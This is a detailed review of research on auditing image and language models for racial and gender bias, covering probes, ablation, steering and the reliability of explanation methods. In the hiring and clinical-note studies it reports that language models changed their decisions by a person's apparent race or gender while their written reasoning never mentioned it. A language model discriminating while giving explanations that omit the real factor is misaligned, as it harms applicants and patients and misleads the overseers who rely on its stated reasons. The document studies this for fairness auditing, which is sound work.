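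For the collarbones, the researchers could compare Black and white patients within bedside X-rays and, separately, within standard ones. Eyeliner allows a better test, because researchers can photograph the same women with and without it and compare the classifier's errors on the two sets.

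## Race and gender in a model's internal representations

In the collarbone example, researchers had trained the classifier to predict race. Most medical software is built for another task, such as detecting fluid around the lungs, but it may also learn to detect a patient's race. An auditor with access to the model's internal numbers can check for this with a probe, but it is much harder to find out whether the model uses that information.

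### Training and checking a probe

To probe a disease classifier for race, an auditor runs X-rays of patients whose race is known through it and records the numbers that one layer computes for each picture. The classifier itself doesn't change. The auditor then trains a simple second classifier, the probe, to predict race from those numbers:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the layer's numbers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The function σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Concept scores start from a direction found in much the same way. The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUC for Black patients measures how well the probe tells them apart from everyone else.

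A powerful probe could learn to predict race from almost any detailed representation of an image, whether or not the model had learned to, so auditors keep probes simple. They should still test a simple probe on people who weren't in its training data, since it may have memorized those who were. Running the same probe on a network with random weights shows how much of the result comes from the images rather than from what the model learned. Auditors can also check whether age or body weight alone would predict race nearly as well.

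*Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2025) probed three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of animals and objects. Engineers often build new classifiers on top of such networks, and those classifiers could inherit the networks' biases. The faces came from FairFace, which has labels for seven races, nine age bands and two genders, or 126 combinations. Krug and Stober took up to 128 faces from each combination, trained the probes on 90 percent of them and tested on the rest, but memorization was a problem.

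In the middle layers of two of the networks, the probes sorted the training faces into the 126 groups very accurately but did badly on new faces. A probe on one early layer would have had 101 million weights, so the researchers shrank the layers first. That probe still had about two million weights and at most about 14,500 training faces, which left it enough weights to memorize the faces. The researchers conclude that the networks encode these attributes, though not in a form that a linear probe can reliably separate. They expect a nonlinear classifier to do better, but they didn't test one.

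Krug and Stober also averaged the networks' activations for each group and compared the patterns by eye. Age made the largest difference in all three networks, and race made a smaller one. Gender differences appeared mainly between the ages of 10 and 59, when hairstyles, make-up and beards differ most. These differences, which the researchers call biases, show only that the networks encode age, race and gender. They did not measure how a classifier built on these networks treats people from different groups.

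### Race in chest X-rays

Radiologists generally assume they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict self-reported race and got AUCs between 0.94 and 0.99 for Black patients on chest X-rays. The AUCs were still 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from a dataset the networks hadn't trained on. For mammograms, the AUC was 0.81.

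The researchers found no simple explanation for how the networks recognized race. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. The networks still recognized race after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole.

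Other kinds of scan may be different. According to *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted race less accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart and didn't do well on videos from another institution. They seemed to rely on known differences between the patient groups.

Gichoya and colleagues trained these networks to detect race, so the high AUCs show that the images contain racial information, but not whether a disease classifier uses it. In their discussion, they went further and wrote that medical models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes for different races. Their evidence for this was indirect. Other researchers had found racial disparities in disease classifiers, while Gichoya and colleagues had shown that networks could recognize race and had predicted race from a disease classifier's internal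 representations.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, objected to that last step. They argued that a probe can succeed even if the classifier doesn't use race at all. Suppose a layer has only two numbers:

| Patient | First number | Second number | Disease score (sum) | Race probe (first minus second) |
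|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, ill | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| White, ill | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Black, healthy | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| White, healthy | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The probe identifies everyone's race correctly. The disease score uses the same two numbers but does not differ by race, because the direction for race is at right angles to the direction for disease. If the two directions were not at right angles, race would affect the score.

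The researchers then ran the probe on four networks, using a sample of 127,118 X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection:

| Network probed | AUC, white patients | AUC, Asian patients | AUC, Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease classifier trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease classifier trained on white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet classifier | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
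| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe did as well on the ImageNet classifier, which had never trained on X-rays, as it did on the disease classifiers. An auditor who saw only the first row might have concluded that the network learned to recognize race by learning to detect disease.

A probe on a late layer could miss a bias in a model's decisions. The invented lender, for example, flagged men who rent and women who own their homes. It used sex in every decision, but nobody's sex could be inferred from the one number its rule computed. Glocker and colleagues describe a positive probe as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a model uses an attribute, so "necessary" is slightly too strong.

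### Three further tests of the disease classifiers

Glocker and colleagues next asked whether the classifiers treated racial groups differently and whether race was the likely reason, starting with the errors. The software sets one threshold for everyone, chosen so that 20 percent of ill patients get the label "no finding", meaning the X-ray looks healthy. Among ill Black patients, the rate was 23 percent in CheXpert and 25 percent in MIMIC-CXR, a second public collection.

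Black patients in these collections were younger on average and more often healthy, so the researchers resampled the test set to make the racial groups equal in size and similar in age and disease rates. The figures for Black patients fell to 20 and 21 percent, which suggests that most of this gap came from the makeup of the test set. But on the resampled test set, the classifier trained on CheXpert still detected fewer cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients, at 72 percent compared with 78 percent in white patients.

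Glocker and colleagues also trained a single network to predict disease, sex and race together. If race helped to detect disease, this training might have improved disease detection, but the disease AUCs stayed about the same. That could also mean that the original classifier was already using race fully. They think this unlikely, because the combined network predicted race with an average AUC about 0.17 higher than that of the probe on the original classifier.

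Finally, they used principal component analysis to find the directions in the latent space along which the internal numbers vary most. In the original classifier, the main direction separated ill from healthy patients, with no visible grouping by race or sex. In the combined network, sex was clearest in the first direction, disease in the second, and race in the third and fourth. Principal component analysis always puts these directions at right angles, so the result looks like the two-number example.

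The researchers found no strong evidence that the classifiers used race, but they warn that a weak relationship may not be visible in a plot. Their statistical tests did find one in the scores for pleural effusion, which were distributed differently for Black patients than for white or Asian patients. This difference is consistent with the missed cases. Race, wrong labels in the training data and too few Black patients could each be responsible.

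Researchers still disagree about how much to infer from a model's encoding of race or gender. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that models that detect disease in X-ray, skin and eye images all encode age, race and sex, and argues that this encoding leads to unequal performance. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes measuring this link instead of assuming it, by checking whether a model becomes less fair as it encodes the attribute more strongly.

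### Taking the information away

A more direct test of use is ablation, which removes part of the model's internal information and measures how the output changes. Setting a component to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so researchers often replace the component's output with its average over many pictures, a method called mean ablation. If a component adds 5 to a score for women and 3 for men, and the pictures show equal numbers of each, mean ablation makes it add 4 for everyone. Its average contribution stays the same, but its output no longer varies with gender or anything else in the picture.

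Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, applied a similar idea to six general-purpose image models and 230,697 chest X-rays. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they used a linear formula to estimate how much it contributed to each of a model's internal numbers, subtracted that contribution, and trained a new disease classifier on what was left. A large fall in the AUC would mean the characteristic had been useful for detecting disease.

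Sex was the easiest characteristic for a probe to detect, with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the disease AUC by less than 0.001. Race had a probe AUC of 0.83, and removing it lowered the disease AUC by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to detect than either, with a probe AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the disease AUC by 0.018, about twelve times as much as removing race. The strength of a characteristic's association with the disease in the patient records mattered most, explaining about half the variation in the size of the drop.

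This is good evidence that whether a model encodes a characteristic is a poor guide to whether it uses it, but it doesn't show that race has no effect on the scores. The new classifier could make up for the lost information by using something correlated with race. The AUC across all patients can also stay the same while the scores of one small group shift. And the subtraction removed only the information a linear formula could find. A more flexible classifier could still predict race from the remainder with an AUC of 0.91. The researchers tried nonlinear removal on five of the characteristics, and sex and race still mattered least.

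The disease AUCs for the four racial groups differed by 0.069 on average, far more than the 0.0015 lost by removing race. Removing both race and the heart conditions correlated with it didn't close the gap. Kim and colleagues found that the gap followed differences in how common each disease was in each group.

### Four attention heads in CLIP

Removing a characteristic from a model's final list of numbers can't show which parts of the network put it there. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, published in March 2026, describes a search for those parts in a version of CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. CLIP can guess someone's job by comparing a photograph with the names of occupations. The researchers tested the model on 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations.

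CLIP's image network has 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads. An attention head is a small component that gathers information from different patches of the picture. The network's final list of numbers is a sum of contributions from the heads and other components, so researchers can study each of the 384 heads separately.

For each head and occupation, they averaged the head's contribution over all the photographs of people in that occupation. They used cosine similarity to compare this average with CLIP's vectors for the occupation and for texts such as "female person" and "male person". Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They flagged a head as suspect if, for at least one occupation, its average was clearly more similar to one gender's vector than to the next closest and also had some similarity to the occupation's vector.

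The researchers had to set thresholds for "clearly" and "some". They tried 2,400 pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that reduced measured bias the most without lowering accuracy. This left four heads, all near the end of the network, named L21H2 (layer 21, head 2), L21H10, L22H14 and L23H4.

The measure of bias was Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / N)

N is the number of photographs, and χ² measures how far the actual counts of each label for men and women differ from the counts expected if gender made no difference. (This is the form for two groups.) V is 0 if men and women get every label at the same rate and 1 if the person's gender can be predicted perfectly from the label.

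Mean ablation of the four heads lowered V from 0.381 to 0.362, a fall of 5 percent, and raised accuracy from 64.30 to 64.72 percent. As a control, the researchers removed four random heads from the same layers and repeated this ten times. V stayed at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002, so the effect depended on which heads were removed. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because the researchers had chosen the four heads partly by their effect on V in the same photographs. A test on new photographs would be more convincing.

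It is also unclear what the 0.381 refers to. The paper describes it as an average over the 19 occupations with significant gender differences, but only two of them have a V above 0.3, so their average must be lower than 0.381. If the researchers pooled all the photographs instead, V would partly reflect differences between the jobs of men and women in the collection.

The results for doctors are easier to interpret, and much larger. They come from 180 photographs of male doctors and 179 of female doctors:

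| | Men labeled "doctor" | Men labeled "nurse" | Women labeled "doctor" | Women labeled "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 37.2% | 39.4% | 13.4% | 78.2% |
| Without L23H4 | 38.3% | 37.8% | 26.3% | 60.9% |
| Without all four heads | 38.3% | 36.7% | 29.6% | 55.3% |

Ablation reduced the gap between women and men wrongly labeled "nurse" from 38.8 to 18.6 points, and a single head, L23H4, accounted for most of the change. Women doctors also got the correct label more than twice as often as before. This is strong evidence that something in L23H4's output pushes pictures of women doctors toward "nurse". Whether gender alone is responsible is less certain, because ablation removes everything the head computes from the picture.

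Accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 points because the same heads had helped CLIP recognize them. Of the 19 occupations, 11 improved, 7 got worse and one didn't change. The researchers therefore recommend ablation for finding bias rather than fixing it, and present their work as early evidence that the search is feasible.

The same search for age found three heads, including L23H4 again. Removing them lowered V for age only from 0.224 to 0.222. CLIP recognized 89.3 percent of young guards and 44.8 percent of older ones, and removing the heads didn't improve recognition of older guards at all. The researchers suggest that CLIP spreads information about age across many components, but they acknowledge that their ranking may be bad at finding it. There was also less age bias to find, since only seven occupations had significant differences by age.

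### Language models that screen job applicants

Language models can also score people or make yes-or-no decisions about them from text such as a résumé. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models the same résumé with names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman. They asked the models whether to interview the candidate, and every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

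With a simple prompt, the four openly available models tested showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a description of Meta's culture from its careers page. One model's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all leading commercial models at the time, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every clear gap favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

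The models' explanations did not reveal any of this. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. In one case, the model accepted a Black woman for "strong technical fundamentals" and rejected a white man with the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at modern technology companies.

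To reduce the gaps in the open models, Karvonen and Marks edited their internal numbers. They ran a separate set of invented decision scenarios through each model and subtracted the average numbers for one group from the average for the other. After rescaling, this gave a direction u for race, and they found another for gender in the same way. They then changed each list of numbers v to

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

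where v · u is the list's position along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. For example, suppose texts about white people average 3 along the race direction and texts about Black people average 1. The midpoint is 2, so a résumé at 2.6 moves to 2, and so does every other résumé. Positions along directions at right angles to u stay the same. The researchers made this change in every layer and for every word or part of a word.

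The gaps fell to under 2.5 points in every test, and usually to under 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in the alumni group of a historically Black college such as Howard or a mostly white one such as Georgetown. The directions came from scenarios unrelated to these colleges, so this is good evidence that the models had been inferring race from the college.

The edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. One model, Gemma-3 12B, accepted 53.5 percent of candidates in the realistic setting before the edit and 67.0 percent after it. This increase looks too large to be mainly the correction of bias, which is how Karvonen and Marks explain such changes. Closing even a 12-point racial gap by raising the lower group would add only 6 points to the average, and the gender gaps were generally smaller. The edit probably also made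 the model less strict with everyone, which an employer would need to check before using the edited model.

### Sparse autoencoders and clinical notes

Averaging two groups gives a direction for an attribute the auditor has already chosen. Sparse autoencoders can also suggest what else the model associates with that attribute. A single internal number in a language model usually helps represent many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's list of numbers as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. It is trained to reconstruct the original list from the few nonzero entries. The entries in the longer list, called latents, often respond to one recognizable topic.

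In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 latents to two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. They ran hospital discharge notes through the models and trained a probe to predict from the latents whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3 percent of the notes mentioned race. The most useful latent responded to references to African Americans, and by itself predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

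The same latent also responded to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. This is the best evidence for the method, because an auditor might not have thought to test for those associations. But the auditor has to read the notes to find them, because ready-made descriptions of latents can be badly wrong for medical text. For example, a latent described as being about vehicle repairs responded to mentions of heart valve replacements.

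Next, Ahsan and Wallace turned the latent up and asked the models whether each patient was likely to become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a latent for white people changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and 9 points in the larger one. As in the hiring study, none of the models' explanations mentioned race.

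This probably changes more than the patient's race, though the researchers describe it as changing only race. The latent also responds to gunshot wounds and police altercations, so turning it up may suggest violence directly. The researchers also chose how far to turn it up based partly on how many "yes" answers resulted. The experiment shows that the latent can affect the answer, but the 80 points do not estimate how differently the model treats real Black patients.

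Turning off the latent worked well in a simple task. When the smaller model wrote fictional cases of cocaine abuse, 88 percent of the patients were Black. Instructing the model to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64 percent, and turning off the latent lowered it to 46 percent.

Switching off race latents worked much less well on more realistic questions, such as whether a patient's notes showed a risk of a particular disease, or whether a patient should get pain medication. The models' answers shifted when the researchers changed the stated race, but switching off seven to nine race latents had no effect on this difference in three of five tests and reduced it only slightly in the other two. Telling the models to ignore race reduced the difference in four of the five, though it overcorrected in the cocaine test. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the models' representation of race may be more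 spread out and mixed with medical concepts in these tasks. An auditor who relied on the latents alone could have wrongly concluded that race hardly affected the answers.

Instructions worked better than internal edits in Ahsan and Wallace's study, the reverse of what Karvonen and Marks found. The two studies used different tasks, models and edits. Karvonen and Marks changed a whole direction in every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace removed a few latents from one layer. Removing latents from five layers didn't help.

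Removing a whole direction also worked better than switching off individual latents in a test on image search. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make CLIP's search results for celebrity portraits match the mix of men and women in the collection. They measured the mismatch with a statistic that is 0 for a perfect match. Switching off gender latents in the usual way raised the statistic from 0.114 to 0.260, although the result varied widely between runs. Combining selected latents into a single direction and removing it lowered the statistic to 0.079.

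An auditor with race or gender labels can find such a direction by averaging, without training a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is more useful for finding associations like the one with cocaine, which the auditor can then test by editing the text of the notes.

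## How reliably explanations reveal a bias that is known to be there

Ahsan and Wallace knew that switching off race latents understated the effect of race only because they had also changed the patients' stated race. Auditors often have no such check, so when a heat map shows nothing suspicious, they can't tell whether the classifier is fair or the heat map missed a bias.

Researchers can measure how often explanations miss a bias by planting one. They alter the training data so that a model learns a shortcut, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether an explanation reveals it. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss such a shortcut, as Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) showed with chest X-rays in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They added marks, such as a hospital tag, to X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts and trained classifiers to detect the condition. The classifiers seemed more accurate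 as more of these X-rays had the mark, in both the training and test images. When all of these X-rays had the mark, the AUC was almost 1.

### A tag, stripes and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three signals in training images: a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Their classifiers estimated children's bone development from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognized ten breeds of dog. Each signal appeared in only one class. For example, the only hand X-rays with the tag were those of children in the class just before puberty.

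To confirm that a classifier relied on a signal, the researchers added the signal to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes, then counted how many it now assigned to the signal's class. They called a classifier biased if more than 85 percent of the images switched, and normal if fewer than 10 percent switched for every class and signal.

They then used three measures to judge the heat maps. The known-signal measure applies when an auditor already suspects the tag and examines tagged images. It compares the biased model's map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The cause-for-concern measure applies when an auditor doesn't know about the tag and sees only untagged images. It compares the biased model's maps with a normal model's, because if they look alike, nothing will alert the auditor. The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps for tagged images.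 If those look alike, a normal model may seem to rely on the tag too.

These are the results for the hand X-rays. A score of 1 means two maps are identical. The researchers treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

| Measure | Tag, plain gradients | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, plain gradients | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
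| Cause for concern (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The heat maps showed the tag when the researchers knew to look for it, but they did not show the blur. Guided Backpropagation scored best on the known tag, although it had failed the earlier sanity checks. It was also the most likely to raise a false alarm.

False alarms were a serious problem even for plain gradients. With the dog classifiers, maps for tagged photographs had a similarity to the ideal map of 0.71 for the biased model and 0.76 for the normal one. An auditor who saw a bright tag on one of these maps couldn't have told whether the model used the tag.

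Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the maps don't reveal a signal the auditor doesn't know about. Their evidence for the tag is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because the gradient maps of the biased and normal models did look different, with a similarity of only 0.37. But two normal models might differ just as much, and an auditor with only one model has nothing to compare it with.

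Concept scores detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, and they gave fewer false alarms than heat maps. They were less reliable at detecting the blur. When the researchers tested only the parts of the hand that radiologists examine, the scores didn't differ significantly between biased and normal models. The researchers also tried an automatic method that cuts images into pieces and treats them as possible concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

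The third kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence on an answer. It revealed tagged training images, but only when the auditor started from a tagged test image.

### What 200 users concluded

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge the dog classifiers. Some saw only the classifier's answers, and others also saw one kind of explanation. The researchers warned one group about possible misleading signals and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

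| Explanation shown | Unwarned, normal model | Unwarned, biased model | Warned, normal model | Warned, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the biased model. The researchers therefore describe all three kinds of explanation as ineffective for users who had not been warned.

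That is fair if the goal is to keep a biased model out of use, but the explanations did have some effect. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the biased model a point lower than the normal one, while people who saw no explanation rated the two the same. Showing influential training images was less useful because it lowered the ratings of both models equally. One-point differences need some caution, however, because warned participants who saw no explanation rated the biased model a point higher, for no obvious reason.

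### Two replies

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argued that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. They created ideal heat maps and maps of pure noise for a simple task with two shapes, then scored both. On the known-signal measure, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the other two measures, the scores were almost identical. Because these measures barely separate a perfect explanation from noise, they are a poor basis for judging whether an explanation method works.

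Their alternative is to have a program judge the explanations. For each planted signal, they trained 100 biased and 100 normal models to recognize simple shapes. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train a second classifier to tell biased models from normal ones, then tested it on explanations from the other 60. Guessing would be right half the time. With heat maps, the classifier was right 72 to 83 percent of the time on one set of shapes and at least 98 percent on the other. It did nearly as well on the second set even when the image belonged to an unaffected class and didn't contain the signal, where a person looking at the heat map would see nothing wrong.

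So the heat maps contained information about the bias that people couldn't see, but this doesn't give auditors a usable method yet. The second classifier learned from 140 models whose bias the researchers already knew, and an auditor with one commercial product has no such collection. It was also tested on the same signal it was trained on, so the signal was "unknown" only in a limited sense. Nobody has shown that a classifier trained on stripes would detect a bias against short-haired women.

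Sun and colleagues also disputed the pessimism about explanations, by testing more methods. Besides the hospital tag, they planted bright vertical lines and a slanted obstruction at the bottom of the X-ray. They used only X-rays where adding the mark changed the classifier's answer, and measured how much of the mark fell within the brightest tenth of the heat map.

SHAP did best among the post-hoc methods. It was very good at finding the tag but had difficulty with the bright lines, probably because it scores whole patches of the image and a small tag fits inside one patch. Attri-Net, a classifier that draws a map for each disease and bases its answer on the maps, gave the most consistent results. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the classifier relied on the mark.

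These results are a good reason to prefer SHAP to gradient methods for this kind of image. They don't show whether SHAP would reveal a mark whose location is unknown, which is a harder question, because the researchers used the mark's known location to compute the score. They left tests with human users for later work.

### From hospital tags to skin tone

The tag results probably overstate how well explanations find racial or gender bias. A tag sits in a corner where nothing else affects the answer, so a heat map that highlights that corner is easy to interpret. A highlighted face is much harder to interpret, and people can't see race in X-rays at all. In this respect race is more like the blur, which the heat maps missed.

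The planted signals were also unusually strong, and a weaker effect should be harder to see. Adding a planted signal changed the answer for more than 85 percent of images, whereas adding lipstick changed about 16 percent of the "not smiling" answers from Denton and colleagues' smile classifier.

Auditors have the advantage of knowing in advance that race and gender matter, so they can test for them explicitly. But the feature that carries the bias may still surprise them, as the collarbones did.

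Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, tested a bias linked to skin tone. They trained a fair face recognition model on a balanced set of synthetic faces, and two biased models on data in which one group appeared only from the front: dark-skinned people for one model and light-skinned people for the other. Forty people then each compared heat maps from different models in 32 rounds.

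When only the dark-skinned faces were limited to front views, participants chose the fair model 52.8 percent of the time, close to guessing. When only the light-skinned faces were limited, they chose the biased model 58.1 percent of the time. The second result was statistically significant in a binomial test (p = 0.005), but the test treats every choice as independent, and each person made many. Either way, the heat maps didn't help people find the bias. This fits the concern about location, since a heat map of a face recognition model will usually highlight the face whether or not the model was trained on enough similar faces.

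### Tests on income and hate speech

Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, studied tables of personal records. They trained models to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, using the 1994 Adult census data and 2023 census data from California and Louisiana. They then explained the predictions with LIME and SHAP. They didn't plant a bias, but they did retrain the models without sex as an input, which gives a rough idea of how much it had mattered:

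| | Adult | California | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between men and women in predicted high incomes | 16.5 points | 10.8 points | 25.6 points |
| The same gap after retraining without sex | 15.2 points | 6.4 points | 12.9 points |
| Difference between men and women in the LIME attribution to sex | 0.132 | 0.116 | 0.216 |
| Difference between men and women in the SHAP attribution to sex | 0.014 | 0.076 | 0.194 |

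Removing sex reduced the gap by 1.3 points in Adult, 4.4 in California and 12.7 in Louisiana. The SHAP differences increase in the same order, but the LIME difference is larger for Adult than for California. An auditor who used only LIME could have concluded that sex was the main problem in Adult, even though removing it hardly changed the gap.

This is modest evidence for SHAP, since it comes from only three datasets and the retrained models could replace sex with proxies. In Adult, marital status and relationship contributed more after the researchers removed sex. Papanikou and colleagues say that the feature rankings can be trusted because removing the top-ranked inputs changed the predictions more than removing random ones. That test is easy to pass, and it doesn't show that the attribution to sex was right.

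Correlated inputs make explanations less reliable. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five explanation methods on data designed to have known answers, and found that correlation between inputs affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. Race and gender are usually correlated with many other inputs, so auditors can't avoid this problem by switching methods.

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations can identify biased predictions in hate speech detection. In each online comment, they replaced the words for one group with words for another, such as "black" with "white", and recorded how much the model's predicted probability changed. They used this change as the reference measure of the prediction's bias, then checked whether it was larger when an explanation gave the group word a large attribution.

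On comments about race, the best method had a correlation of 0.66 with the reference test for BERT, an older language model. For the newer Qwen3-4B, no method exceeded 0.32. A version of SHAP reached 0.21 for BERT and 0.02 for Qwen3-4B. The best method for BERT removes a word and records how the output changes, which is close to the reference test itself, so some agreement was likely.

Gradients were better at sorting predictions into a more biased half and a less biased half than the weak correlations suggest. The researchers used them to rank 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions by sensitivity to the group word. Swapping the word changed the probability by an average of 5.0 percentage points in the top half and 0.09 points in the bottom half. Part of this difference may come from the model's confidence, because a single word has little effect on a nearly certain prediction. But the ranking worked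 far better than prompting Qwen3-4B to judge its own predictions. That method flagged only 86 of them as biased, and the swap affected those less than the rest.

The explanations were much less useful for choosing a fairer model. The researchers ranked versions of each model, including some trained or prompted to be less biased, by how much they relied on group words. None of the explanation methods consistently ranked the versions as well as the swap test did on a separate set of comments. The swap test ranked the versions of the newer models perfectly. Wang and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing bias also change how attributions behave, so a smaller attribution in one model than in another may not mean less bias. The swap test is therefore a better way for a company to compare two products, and it usually takes less computation.

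The study also included a small test in which people used explanations of 48 predictions to rate how much each prediction relied on racial bias. With the best method, their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the reference. The correlation was only 0.12 with the method they found easiest to interpret, so an explanation that seems clear may be a poor guide to bias.

### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

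Explanations can be accurate on average but much less accurate for some groups. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured fidelity, or how closely a simple explanatory model matches the outputs of the model it explains. Their data covered incomes, law students' exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. The average difference in fidelity between groups reached 7 percent, and fidelity for the group with the least accurate explanations was up to 21 percent below the overall average. Weighting groups more evenly when training the explanatory model reduced these gaps but didn't eliminate them.

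These errors matter for an audit because they can change how biased a model looks. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

gap in the explanation = gap in the model + (average error for group A − average error for group B)

where the gap is the difference between the groups' average outputs, and an error is the explanatory model's output minus the real model's. Suppose a model flags 40 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B, a gap of 20 points. A surrogate copies every decision for group B but fails to flag 12 of the 40 people in group A. It agrees with the model on 188 of 200 people, or 94 percent, yet shows a gap of only 8 points. If it had also wrongly flagged 12 other people in group A, its fidelity would be lower but the gap would be exactly right. An auditor should therefore check the direction of the errors in each group as well as the overall fidelity.

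Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, compared six methods that explain one decision at a time, using three datasets, and found similar differences between groups. These differences were more likely when the model was a neural network than when it was a simple weighted sum, and SHAP was among the methods more prone to them.

One paper describes a hypothetical diagnostic model that wrongly relies on the hospital's name for both men and women. If the explanations are accurate for men, doctors will see the mistake and use their own judgment. If the explanations for women wrongly point to fever and heart rate, doctors will trust the model and misdiagnose more women.

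### What an explanation can rule out

An accurate explanation of one decision can reveal very little about the model's other decisions. Suppose two lenders' scores rise by 0.01 for every extra $1,000 of income, but one lender also subtracts 0.3 from the scores of women earning more than $40,000. For a woman earning $30,000, a small change in income has the same effect on both scores, and changing her sex has no effect on either, so an auditor couldn't tell the lenders apart from explanations of her scores. But if the auditor knew that each score was a plain weighted sum, an explanation of one applicant's score would give the weights that lender uses for everyone.

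*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) develops this idea into a general theory, in which an explanation is informative if it narrows the range of models that could have produced it. Under this definition, gradient explanations are not informative if the auditor knows only that the model is differentiable (roughly, that it has no jumps or corners). Auditors therefore need to know something about the model's form, or have many explanations from different parts of the data, before they can generalize.

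A model's owner can also manipulate its explanations to hide bias, which *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) treats as a structural risk of all post-hoc explanations.

Researchers have often promised more than this evidence supports. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck and colleagues (2024) sorted claims from 175 articles about how explainable AI benefits fairness into seven types. They found that the claims were often vague, lacked a clear idea of fairness, or didn't match what the methods can do. They recommend that anyone making such a claim name the method, the kind of fairness, and who is supposed to benefit.

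Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, distinguish bias that a system produces from bias that reflects wider inequality. If a hiring model scores women lower because they have fewer years of work experience, attributing the lower scores to experience can't show whether the model overvalues experience or accurately reflects a labor market in which women take more career breaks.

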